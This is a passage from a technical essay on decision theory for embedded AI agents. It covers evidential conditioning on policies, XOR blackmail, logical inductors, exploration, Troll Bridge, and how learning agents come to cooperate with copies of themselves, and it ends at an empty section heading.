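Hebbar's procedure starts from a person's guess about which logical facts cause which. An agent can do without the guess if it doesn't ask about causes at all. On this view, the consequences of a policy are simply what the agent expects to happen given that it follows the policy. The agent treats "my algorithm implements policy π" as a possible piece of news, works out what else it would believe on hearing it, and chooses the policy with the best prospects:

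choose the π that maximises E[U | my algorithm implements π]

Conditioning on one's own policy is EDT applied to policies instead of acts. It needs no graph or list of the agent's copies, because conditioning on a policy updates the agent's expectations about everything correlated with it. The agent must assign probabilities to unproved mathematical facts as well as physical ones, since the outputs of programs are mathematical facts. This approach also faces the standard objection to EDT that an act can be evidence of a good outcome without helping to bring it about.

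### Acts and policies

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study an agent that acts and observes repeatedly over a fixed lifetime. A hidden state of the world, such as an infection, may influence both what the agent does and what it observes. After a history h, the agent considers an action a and needs a probability for its next observation e. There are three ways to calculate it:

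- Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)
- Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, and all later actions follow π)
- Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal agent gains nothing from a fourth version, which intervenes on the whole future policy. Intervening on a later action provides no evidence about anything earlier, so the probability of the next observation stays the same.

The two evidential versions can disagree. In one example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also makes them ill. The agent may later meet a kitten, and it can first pay to see a doctor, who would find and remove the parasite. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet any kitten it meets, counts this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent has no such evidence until a kitten appears, so it prefers to see the doctor. Here conditioning on more of the policy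 makes the agent worse at looking after itself. The parasite is a common cause, like the smoking lesion, and it can affect the agent's plans as well as its acts.

Conditioning on a future policy also does not make an agent updateless. Everitt and colleagues describe a Newcomb problem in which the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents refuse to look, because they know that they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents. Lewis had this sort of behavior in mind when he accused EDT of managing the news and wrote that it "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the accusation but disagree that the ordinary Newcomb problem, which Lewis used as evidence, supports it. FDT also takes one box in that problem, and it does not manage the news.

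### XOR blackmail

A better test is a problem in which EDT disagrees with both CDT and FDT. *termite dilemma* describes one, usually called XOR blackmail, although Yudkowsky objects that it isn't blackmail in the normal sense. An honest and excellent predictor writes to a building's owner that either the owner will pay the predictor or the building already has termites, but not both. The predictor didn't put the termites there, and sends the letter only if this statement is true.

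Suppose there is a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000, and the predictor wants $100. An owner who has read the letter and conditions on her act reasons that if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $100, but if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $10,000. She therefore pays, which makes the letter true.

Now compare the policies before any letter has come:

| Policy on receiving a letter | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
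|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter: $10,000 | Letter: $100 | $199 |
| Refuse | Letter: $10,000 | No letter: $0 | $100 |

Refusing is better by $99. The probability of termites is 1% under either policy, so adopting the policy of paying is not evidence that the building is sound. The policy affects only when the letter arrives. A payer gets one whenever she has no termites, and a refuser gets one whenever she has them. Paying correlates with a sound building only among owners who have received a letter, because the predictor uses this rule to choose who receives one.

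Conditioning on one's policy is the best answer to the objection that conditioning treats correlation as control. If an agent conditions on its policy using the beliefs it held before receiving the letter, the misleading correlation doesn't arise. But this works only for correlations that an observation creates, so it doesn't help with the parasite, which correlates with the agent's policy from the start. There the defender of EDT has to reply, as with the smoking lesion, that the agent has already learned what it can from its own inclinations.

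### What it means to follow a policy

The calculation also depends on what the agent conditions on. Everitt and colleagues define following a policy as the set of all histories in which the agent takes the actions the policy prescribes. A history in which no letter arrives is then consistent with both policies.

Suppose the owner initially thinks she is as likely to be a payer as a refuser, and judges policies by this definition from the start. Conditioning on "if a letter comes, I pay" rules out only the 0.5% of cases in which she has termites, gets a letter and refuses. The expected cost is then $100. Conditioning on "if a letter comes, I refuse" rules out the 49.5% of cases in which she has no termites, gets a letter and pays. Because those cases cost her little, removing them raises the expected cost to about $198. This reverses the ranking, so she decides to pay.

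*conditioning on conditionals* finds the same fault in a simpler case. An agent sees one of two observations and takes one of two actions, and all four combinations have probability 1/4. If it conditions on "if I see the first observation, I take the first action", it rules out one combination and spreads the probability evenly over the other three. The probability of the first observation falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the choice of a response shouldn't affect it. The post proposes moving the ruled-out combination's probability to the combination of the first observation and the first action, which keeps the probability of the first observation at 1/2.

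That repair overcorrects, because the agent now believes that it can never affect what it observes. The post notes that this is bad in the transparent Newcomb problem. It is also bad in XOR blackmail, where fixing the chance of a letter at one half makes paying appear to cost $100 on average and refusing $5,050. The post suggests conditioning on the choice of every instance of the agent at once, including the one in the predictor's head, but calls this unsatisfying because the agent would have to know in advance where all its copies are.

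To get $199 and $100, the owner must condition on what her algorithm would output if she received a letter, whether or not one comes. An agent that does this needs probabilities for facts about code, including its own.

### How a logical inductor forms probabilities

A *logical inductor* supplies such probabilities by running an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical sentence φ has a share that will be worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, traders can buy or sell the share at the price Pₙ(φ), which is the inductor's probability for φ on that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover proves sentences from a set of axioms and outputs them.

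The traders are programs that run in a reasonable time (polynomial time). Prices satisfy the *logical induction criterion* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. The known algorithm simulates a growing list of traders with limited budgets and sets each day's prices so that their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

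The criterion forces the prices to reflect any pattern that a trader could exploit. For example, suppose a sequence of sentences is about digits of π too far out to calculate in time, and about a tenth of the sentences are true, with no detectable pattern. If the prices stayed at 30 cents, a trader could grow rich by selling shares in every sentence, so the prices must approach 10 cents, even without a proof about any particular digit.

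A decision rule can use these prices directly. Let Aₙ be the output of an agent that consults the inductor on day n, and Uₙ the utility that results. The agent takes

Aₙ = the action a with the highest Eₙ[Uₙ | Aₙ = a]

where Eₙ is the expectation that the day's prices imply. This is the simplest form of *logical inductor decision theory*. The condition "Aₙ = a" is a sentence about the agent's own program. A trader can bet on utility under this condition with a conditional contract, which the market cancels and refunds if the agent does something else.

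In the twin dilemma against a separately written program S′, the agent needs only a price for "S′ plays left" given "S plays top", not a proof that S′ is equivalent to its own program S. If that price is 0.8, and the price for "S′ plays right" given "S plays bottom" is also 0.8, then top has an expected payoff of 1.6 and bottom 1.4, so the agent cooperates. This also works when the programs label their actions differently, because a trader can bet that one program's "left" goes with the other's "top".

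### When the agent has proved the xor

XOR blackmail is harder for such an agent if the disaster is a mathematical fact. Suppose that a long calculation determines whether the building will need $10,000 of repairs. The agent has no time to finish the calculation and gives a 1% probability to the repairs being needed. Instead of a letter, the predictor sends a proof, starting from the agent's source code, that exactly one of "the agent pays" and "the repairs are needed" is true. The agent checks the proof and finds no error.

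The theorem now has probability 1. The probability of repairs is 0 given that the agent pays and 1 given that it refuses. The agent conditions on its output, so it compares a loss of $100 with a loss of $10,000 and pays. Declining to update on observations doesn't help, because the theorem isn't an observation. The agent could have found it by thinking. Drescher's agent faced the same difficulty with its unrelated digit of π.

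Experiments wouldn't correct the mistake. Suppose the agent sometimes picks its response at random and judges each act only by those trials. If the predictor foresees the random choices too, there are no repairs whenever the agent randomly pays after a proof, and there are repairs whenever it randomly refuses. This is why a causal variant of logical inductor decision theory, which judges acts by such trials, learns to pay.

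The sums of $199 and $100 are still correct, but the agent can calculate them only by using its probabilities from before it knew the theorem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* points out that a logical inductor has no Bayesian prior to return to. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a substitute: run an inductor briefly, and have it choose a policy for using the results of a longer run. The post expresses doubt that this offers the insight one would want from a real solution.

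### Actions the agent never takes

A more basic weakness of the decision rule is that when an action isn't taken, the market never tests its prices for what would have followed from it. *Two Major Obstacles* shows this with the five-and-ten problem.

A logical inductor can have one trader that starts with most of the money. Each day this trader buys conditional contracts that push the expected utility of taking the 5 to 5, and of taking the 10 to 0. The agent therefore takes the 5. The contracts about taking the 5 were accurate, and the market refunds the contracts about taking the 10. The trader has lost nothing, so it can do the same the next day, and no other trader is rich enough to correct the prices. The market is still a logical inductor, since no trader makes unlimited profits. Like the agent with a spurious proof, this agent avoids an action because of a false belief that persists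 only because the agent avoids the action.

Some readers thought the example was too easy. One replied that an inductor that immediately gave probability 1 to everything proved would take the 10, because "if I take the 10, I get 10" has a simple proof. The reader added that the example represents problems where the agent can't find such a proof and has to generalise from experience. Another suggested adding traders who bet that every action has some minimum probability. This wouldn't bankrupt the bad trader, because its contracts are settled only if the agent actually takes the 10 occasionally.

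The usual repair is *exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability ε, whatever the prices. The bad trader then loses money whenever exploration picks the 10, and in the long run the agent takes the 10 on all but at most a fraction ε of days. Exploration is the probabilistic counterpart of playing chicken. Everitt and colleagues require something similar of the agent's beliefs. Its model must give every action a positive probability, because the agent couldn't condition on an action with probability zero. They admit that the model is then wrong about a deterministic agent.

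Exploration is dangerous if one action is a disaster. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* observes that an exploring agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it. *Two Major Obstacles* considers a different problem more serious. An exploring agent can choose an action either because it looks best or because a random draw picked it, and others may be able to predict only the first kind of choice.

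Suppose the agent receives the note it takes, plus $100 times the probability that its own inductor gives to its taking the 5. This is a Newcomb problem whose predictor has exactly the same information as the agent. The best policy is to take the 5 nearly every time, which earns about $105 a day. But the inductor can't predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever note a random draw picks. The 10 therefore always pays $5 more than the 5 in the exploration data. The agent learns to take the 10 and earns little more than $10 a day.

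The same happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an equally powerful program that tries to imitate the agent. As in Slepnev's objection to random acts, a cooperating imitator doesn't predict the agent's random defections, so the agent learns that defecting leads to a better outcome and defects more often. The imitator comes to expect this and defects too. The agent could have cooperated with this near-copy, but its experiments have led it to believe that the imitator's choice is independent of its own.

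A variant of the rule, in which the agent takes any action whose probability has fallen below ε, fails differently against a predictor who foresees exploration. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent sees a full box only when it is going to take one box. If this happened often, the inductor's probability that the agent takes both boxes on seeing a full one would fall below ε, and the rule would then make the agent take both. The predictor foresees this, so after a limited number of full boxes the agent sees only empty ones.

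### Troll Bridge

Forced exploration and playing chicken also make possible a more surprising failure. *Troll Bridge*, which credits Sam Eisenstat with the results, puts a story to the problem described earlier in which one action pays only if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow it up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent can also wade through the stream. In the first version, the payoffs are these:

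- Crossing, if PA is consistent: 10
- Crossing, if PA is inconsistent: −10
- Not crossing: 0

The agent searches for theorems about what each action yields and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. It crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0. Let W be the statement "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". PA can then carry out the following argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves W, and that the agent nevertheless crosses.
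2. According to its code, the agent crosses only if PA has also proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. Crossing can't yield both −10 and another amount, so PA has in effect proved that the agent doesn't cross. But the agent does cross, and PA can verify this by following the program. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. If PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge and the utility is −10. So if the agent crosses, the utility is −10, which is what W states.
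5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if PA proves W, then W is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves W.

The agent finds the proof of W, sees that not crossing yields 0, and wades.

The refusal to cross is understandable, since a proof-based agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is certain that the bridge *would* explode if it crossed, when it ought to be unsure. It reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

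One reader objected that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful theorem. *Troll Bridge* answers that if the agent's default is changed, the troll can be changed to match, so that the troll always punishes the agent for crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea. It would also be worrying in itself if an agent's good sense depended on its default action.

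### The version with probabilities

An agent that deals in probabilities should be able to accept a small risk. Suppose that its probabilities respect logic, so that anything PA refutes has probability 0, and that it follows these rules:

- If crossing has probability 0, cross.
- If not crossing has probability 0, don't cross.
- Otherwise take the action with the higher expected utility, and don't cross if they are equal.

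The first two rules are a form of playing chicken, and they guarantee that the agent never has to condition on an event with probability 0. If the agent crosses because of the first rule, this troll blows up the bridge.

Suppose again that PA proves W and the agent crosses. Because W has probability 1, crossing has an expected utility of −10 and didn't look better than staying. The agent must therefore have crossed because of the first rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. W is thus true if PA proves it, and by Löb's theorem PA proves W. The agent therefore gives crossing an expected utility of −10 and doesn't cross.

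This time, refusing to cross is plainly a mistake. The proof works even if the explosion lowers utility by only 0.000001. An agent that gave a 1% probability to its logic being faulty, and weighed this risk in the ordinary way, would value crossing at about 9.9. The agent in the example doesn't weigh the risk, because it is certain of the worst outcome whatever it initially believed about PA.

*Troll Bridge* calls this "the real smoking lesion". A hidden fault (inconsistency) would both make the agent cross and cause the harm. The agent avoids crossing because it would be a symptom of the fault. EDT and proof-based reasoning both go wrong here because they evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows, as if the agent had observed it.

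Letting the agent cross at random and see that the bridge holds doesn't help either. Crossing at random is also a dumb reason, so the troll punishes it, and much the same proof goes through. According to *Troll Bridge*, which leaves out the details, a logical inductor agent that explores may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and never chooses to cross again. *passing troll bridge* reports that an inductor whose probabilities jump to 1 as soon as it proves something probably ends in this failure. A standard inductor, whose probabilities may take longer to reflect a proof, also appears able to fail, through a different loophole based on Löb's theorem. The same loophole might let spurious counterfactuals into logical inductor decision theory.

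Agents that learn by trial and error without logic can also have trouble with the troll, because their first random crossings go badly. But one that initially expects the bridge to be safe crosses it and keeps crossing. Whether these agents fail depends on their initial beliefs, whereas the logical agent fails whatever its initial beliefs.

Designers introduced the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but here it helps to produce one. Dropping the rule would again allow ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls.

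### Is the agent's reasoning really faulty?

The first reader to reply to *Troll Bridge* defended the agent, writing that its reasoning sounds sane in plain English. The agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is good, and so has proved its own consistency. That would make it inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up.

The answer was an analogy with chess. A player must work out what a move would lead to before she can call it insane. If she began with "I would have to be mad to play that, and a madwoman would also play the rest of the game badly", she could reject a good move merely because she wasn't going to make it. The reader asked for a realistic case in which an agent would make this mistake, and the reply was that such cases are probably rare. Troll Bridge may be too hard, and agents may have to remain vulnerable to it. It is useful for testing theories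 about what would follow from an action, and the test is fair because an agent that just crossed would be fine.

### Expectations that match without being computed

English has one kind of "if" for learning that something is true and another for supposing it. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is probably false. Theories that condition on an action use the first kind of "if". In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Abram Demski proposes that a rational agent needs both kinds, and that the two should agree about the agent's actual options.

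An agent's counterfactual expectation for an action is what it thinks the action would bring about. Demski claims that if this differs from the agent's conditional expectation, one can sell the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose (a *Dutch book*). This supports EDT. But an agent that calculates its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones fails at Troll Bridge. He concludes that the two should be equal in practice but remain separate quantities, which can differ inside a hypothetical argument.

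Suppose an agent has a counterfactual expectation of 10 for crossing and 0 for not crossing, and acts on these. The proof begins by supposing that PA proves W. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing then drops to −10, but its counterfactual expectation may stay at 10. If it does, the agent still crosses because crossing looks good, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the utility is 10. PA can therefore no longer show that W would be true if PA proved it, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. With no proof of W, the conditional expectation can also be 10, so the two expectations differ only in the case where PA proves W, which never occurs.

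A troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that such a troll punishes everyone who decides differently from EDT, and since EDT doesn't cross either, nobody could cross safely. An agent that stayed away would be doing nothing wrong.

It is difficult to make the expectations agree without deriving one from the other. Demski first considers a permissive theory, inspired by Eisenstat, that treats counterfactuals as subjective, as Bayesians treat prior probabilities. Its main rule is that if the agent does B, whatever it believed would happen if it did B must turn out to be true. This theory lets an agent cross the troll's bridge, but it also lets an agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem forever, which Demski considers a mistake.

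He shows how in a repeated Newcomb problem with $1 in the small box and $10 or nothing in the big one. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes one box, which the predictor foresees perfectly. Traders in the agent's market hold one of two hypotheses:

| | Value of one box | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical causation | 10*p* | 10*p* + 1 |
| Logical causation | 10 | 1 |

Suppose the physical hypothesis dominates, but the agent takes one box anyway and finds $10. The agent's expectation moves to $10 for one box and $11 for both, because the physical hypothesis implies that taking both would have yielded an extra dollar. Traders who bet that both boxes would yield $1 lose their money permanently, since nobody observes what the agent would have got by taking both. Supporters of the logical hypothesis therefore don't profit, even though it is right about every choice the agent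 actually makes.

With conditional contracts, the market would refund bets about the option not taken, and the physical hypothesis would lose its advantage. But ordinary conditional contracts respond to proofs, so they would bring back the failure at Troll Bridge. Demski wants contracts that also refund these bets but don't automatically change price when someone proves that an action leads to a bad result. This means abandoning the textbook formula for conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), even where P(B) isn't zero. He hasn't constructed such contracts, and thinks an agent using them would probably still need the chicken rule.

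Until someone constructs them, the proposal mainly states what a solution should achieve. An agent that stubbornly believed that crossing yields 10 would pass the test, but not for any good reason. The agent needs a method of forming counterfactual expectations and correcting them. If that method resembled logic closely enough to have its own kind of inconsistency, a troll could make the bridge depend on that inconsistency instead. Demski also notes that the proposal isn't updateless, so it leaves counterfactual mugging unsolved.

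A researcher on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from hypotheses that describe the world only partly, asked Demski for an example of an agent doing badly because it didn't respect logic. Demski had none, and didn't claim that an agent that doesn't respect logic is defective. He thought it quite plausible that learning algorithms of this kind cope with Troll Bridge by discarding any hypothesis that fails there, though this wouldn't explain what the correct reasoning is.

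Demski has since studied whether an agent that chooses by expected utility would keep its decision procedure if it could change it. Löb's theorem had seriously obstructed earlier work on this question for agents that must prove their actions acceptable. Stuart Armstrong observed that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation and sketches conditions under which such agents would keep their decision procedure, for several versions of UDT.

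## Learning the dependence from experience

An agent might also learn how its behaviour is related to another system's the way it learns most things, by making predictions and correcting the ones that fail. Suppose it believes that it runs on a computer C, so that its actions and observations are always C's, and that a second computer, C′, has the same initial state and dynamics. As long as both computers receive the same inputs, they must give the same outputs. The agent can therefore infer that if it cooperates, both will cooperate, and if it defects, both will defect, so it cooperates.

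In *Subjective implication decision theory*, the agent chooses by what its beliefs imply about the results of each option. It supposes something about "my action", so the theory doesn't need to define an intervention on a mathematical fact. A CDT agent with the same beliefs would intervene on C's action and leave C′ unchanged. A single round in which the two computers received the same inputs and gave different outputs would refute the belief about C′.

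The theory mostly agrees with EDT. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but also paying in XOR blackmail and refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging once the coin has landed heads. It is vulnerable to spurious proofs unless the agent plays chicken. It also takes the belief about C′ as given, so it needs an account of how an agent would come to hold it.

### What trial and error teaches

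In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the agent estimates how much reward each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what such agents learn when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action (*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*).

One example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day, and an experiment comparing the two styles may favour careful driving. But if many such cars are always careful, drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and cut them off more often. The experiment misses this effect of being known as a careful driver because it only measures the effect of driving carefully on a given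 day.

Newcomb's problem has the same structure in their version. Let *p* be the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. The predictor knows *p* but not how today's random draw will come out, and fills the opaque box with probability *p*. With 10 in the full box and 5 in the other, the average rewards are:

- Taking one box: 10*p*
- Taking both boxes: 10*p* + 5
- Following the policy: 5*p* + 5

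Taking both boxes is better by 5 at every *p*, yet the best policy is to always take one box. The agent's records show only the difference of 5, because the actions in them were taken under nearly the same policy.

Bell and colleagues formalize this using an idea from philosophical decision theory. A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward for an agent that follows that policy. They assume that, in the long run, the learner almost always takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and that its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. Under these assumptions, they prove that the learner can settle only on ratifiable policies. Standard learning rules meet the second assumption if rewards vary continuously with the policy, the learner keeps trying every action, and it adjusts its estimates at suitable rates. In their Newcomb problem,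 the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, which earns 5 when the learner could have earned 10.

In a symmetric game against an opponent that follows the agent's own policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it, meaning that neither could gain by changing strategy alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, mutual defection. If both twins cooperate with probability *p* and randomize independently, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, as before. The policy yields each twin 1 + *p* on average, so both would do best by always cooperating, but a learner that compares actions can't settle on that policy.

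The result depends on what the other party responds to. In the more usual version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the action itself with fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way she doesn't foresee. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary learning problem. The agent would find that one-boxing pays far more on average, so it would learn to take one box. Similarly, twins that shared their random draws would always act alike when they experimented and would learn to cooperate, though Slepnev considered such sharing unrealistic.

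A learner that stops experimenting faces a weaker restriction. Its estimates need to be accurate only for actions it keeps taking, and all the actions its policy takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this restriction, including one-boxing. For example, twins that start with estimates of 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and never experiment, will cooperate forever. Each round confirms their estimate for cooperating, and they never test the one for defecting. An estimate of 1 is correct for a policy of defecting but wrong for a single defection against a twin that goes on cooperating, which would yield 3.

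The learner may also never settle. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will choose, and the only ratifiable policy is to pick each city half the time. A learner that always gives most of the probability to its current favourite can't adopt this policy, so it never settles. Bell and colleagues also simulated a version in which being caught in Aleppo is less bad. The best policy in that version, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. Learners that chose more randomly at first reliably found it, provided they reduced the randomness slowly enough.

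A learner could avoid the restriction by assigning values to whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners settle on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. In the twin dilemma, this learner would compare 1 + *p* for different values of *p* and choose full cooperation. It would have to try each policy long enough for the other party to respond to the change. Bell and colleagues' theorem also doesn't cover agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it.

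### Predicting oneself as part of the world

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents of this last kind. An ordinary Bayesian agent is uncertain about its environment but treats its own policy as separate from that environment. An *embedded* agent is uncertain about which *universe* it lives in. A universe is a complete hypothesis about the agent and everything around it, and assigns a probability to every possible sequence of the agent's actions and *percepts* (its observations and rewards).

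The agent starts with a prior weight for each universe. At every step it does the following:

1. It predicts its own next action by averaging the predictions of all the universes according to their current weights.
2. It chooses and takes an action.
3. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, raising those of universes that gave the action a high probability.
4. It predicts its next percept using the new weights, observes what happens, and updates again.

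An ordinary Bayesian agent lacks the third step because it learns about its environment only from percepts. The embedded agent can also learn about other agents from its own action. If it puts most of its weight on universes in which another program acts as it does, cooperating shifts its weight towards universes in which that program cooperates too.

The agent uses this evidence when it plans. It predicts the results of each action with the action-evidential rule of Everitt and colleagues, which conditions on the action, and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this rule to a causal one because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow for interventions. They don't use FDT or the policy-evidential rule because they consider both hard to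 formalise in their setting.

Their agent is therefore not updateless and does not choose policies in UDT's sense. Even with accurate beliefs, it would pay in XOR blackmail after reading the letter and refuse to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once it was in town. The theory explains how an agent could learn which other systems behave as it does, but not how it could avoid the other mistakes that led people to propose UDT and FDT.

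### How much one's own policy reveals

Each universe pairs a policy π for the agent with an environment ν, which may contain other agents. Meulemans and colleagues measure the connection between them by comparing the universe's prior weight w(π, ν) with the weight it would have if the agent's beliefs about π and ν were independent:

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

They call S the *degree of structural similarity*. Suppose there are two possible policies, one that nearly always cooperates and one that nearly always defects, each with a prior probability of one half. The agent assigns a probability of one half to its opponent being a copy, and otherwise treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw. The universe in which both players nearly always cooperate then has a weight of 0.375. If the policies were independent, its weight would be 0.25. S is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio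 of these weights, log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. Each universe in which the policies differ has a weight of 0.125, so its S is −1 bit.

A universe's prior weight w also limits how badly the agent can predict in that universe. By a standard theorem, its total expected prediction error there is at most −log w. In the example, the limit is about 1.4 bits if the two players are alike and 3 bits if they differ. An agent with independent beliefs would have a limit of 2 bits in both cases. Assuming similarity can therefore speed up learning when the players are alike and slow it down when they differ. These are only upper limits, however, and Meulemans and colleagues warn that the two agents' actual errors may be the same. They do prove that the agent with connected beliefs predicts at least as well as the other on average, with universes weighted by the first agent's own prior.

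If S is 0 for every universe, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. Its actions then give it no evidence about anyone else, and no amount of experience changes this. Experience can strengthen or weaken the hypothesis that another program is similar only if that hypothesis starts with some weight.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that a reasonable prior will give some weight to a dependence between an agent's policy and its environment. Simpler universes deserve more weight by Occam's razor, and a universe with two identical agents has a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. The Solomonoff prior is the standard way to make this precise. It gives a program weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the program's shortest description. They prove that this prior always connects the agent's policy with its environment,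 whichever programming language is used to measure description length. However, the strength of the connection does depend on the language, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the connection is strong enough for cooperation in any particular game.

This approach can also handle a separately written program S′. Its Solomonoff prior weights a universe by summing the weights of all programs that generate the same probabilities, so two programs with different code but the same behaviour count as the same. If S′ also uses different labels, describing it takes only the extra bits needed to describe the relabelling. The agent can learn from observation that S′ and its own program behave in corresponding ways, so it doesn't need a proof that they are equivalent.

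### How twins learn to cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues analyze a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the twin table. Two copies of an agent play each other without knowing they are copies. Each cares only about the current round, so neither cooperates in the hope of being repaid later. Each initially assigns probability α to the other having the same policy, and probability 1 − α to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies.

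Since the two agents have the same program and the same priors, and break ties in the same way, they always act alike. Suppose they have both defected in every round so far, and let *m* be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have produced those defections. If the opponent is a copy, only one policy had to produce them. If the opponent is independent, two had to, and the likelihood has an extra factor of *m*. The probability that the opponent is a copy is therefore

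*q* = α / (α + (1 − α)*m*)

As in the earlier calculation for Row, cooperating is better by 2*q* − 1, so the agent cooperates once *q* exceeds one half. This happens when α is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*). For illustration, let α be 0.2, and suppose that a tenth of the policies, by weight, always defect against a defector, while half of the remaining weight drops out after each round:

| Mutual defections so far | *m* | *q* | Next choice |
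|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.31 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 0.54 | Cooperate |

From the fourth round on, both agents cooperate. Further matching choices can only lower *m* and raise *q*, so they never go back to defecting. But *m* never falls below 0.1 while both are defecting, so agents with too much initial doubt, meaning an α of at most 0.1/1.1 (about 0.09), defect forever despite having the same evidence of similarity as the others.

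The agents learn this from their record of play, without seeing each other's code. The inference can also go wrong. Against a program that always defects, the agent in the table would see the same first three rounds and cooperate in the fourth. It would get nothing, conclude from the mismatch that the opponent isn't a copy, and defect from then on, so the mistake would lower its total payoff by 1. An agent with α above one half would make a more lasting mistake against a program that always cooperates. It would cooperate from the start, take each match as further evidence that the opponent is a copy, and never discover that it could get 3 by defecting.

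### Equilibria that allow for similarity

In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the others' strategies as fixed, which rules out cooperation between twins. Meulemans and colleagues define an alternative, the *subjective embedded equilibrium*, by two conditions:

- Each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions reveal.
- Those beliefs correctly predict what the agents actually do and observe.

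Mutual cooperation between twins can meet both conditions. But if an agent is certain that it will cooperate, the probability that its twin defects given that the agent defects is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Meulemans and colleagues use a limit instead. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. The probability that the twin defects given that the agent does is 1 for every positive ε, so it is also 1 in the limit. Defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2.

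The limit depends on which outcome the agent assigns the small probability ε. If the agent instead gave ε to the outcome in which it defects and its twin cooperates, defecting would be worth 3, and cooperation would no longer be the best response. As ε goes to zero, the two sets of beliefs predict the same observations, so the agent can't tell from the record of play which is right.

In Meulemans and colleagues' definition of an *embedded equilibrium*, a designer or a natural process outside the agents determines which universes are possible, for example by giving all the agents in an experiment the same parameters. This yields a *dependency distribution*, which describes what would happen if an agent took an action that it never takes. A set of policies is an embedded equilibrium if each policy is the best response to the actual universe, using the dependency distribution to evaluate actions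 that are never taken. The distribution has much the same role as the graph G in FDT, and the definition likewise takes it as given.

Game theorists model choices that vary together with the correlated equilibrium, in which players condition their actions on related private messages. But a player who considers ignoring her message still assumes the others will follow theirs. She doesn't take her own deviation as evidence that they will deviate, so a correlated equilibrium can't support cooperation between twins either.

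Their main convergence theorem covers infinitely repeated games in which all players see each other's actions and know their own payoffs. It assumes that each agent's beliefs have a *grain of truth*, meaning that they give positive weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself. It also assumes a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that they give every finite history a positive probability. Under these assumptions, the agents' policies and beliefs eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If all the agents also have the same prior over universes, their behaviour approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

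The theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. The twins with α below 0.09 also reach a subjective embedded equilibrium, by defecting forever. In the 1990s, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that when ordinary Bayesian players' beliefs fit what they observe in such games, their behaviour matches some Nash equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues show by a counterexample that the same doesn't hold for embedded agents, whose behaviour in a subjective embedded equilibrium needn't match any embedded equilibrium.

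### Beliefs that experience never tests

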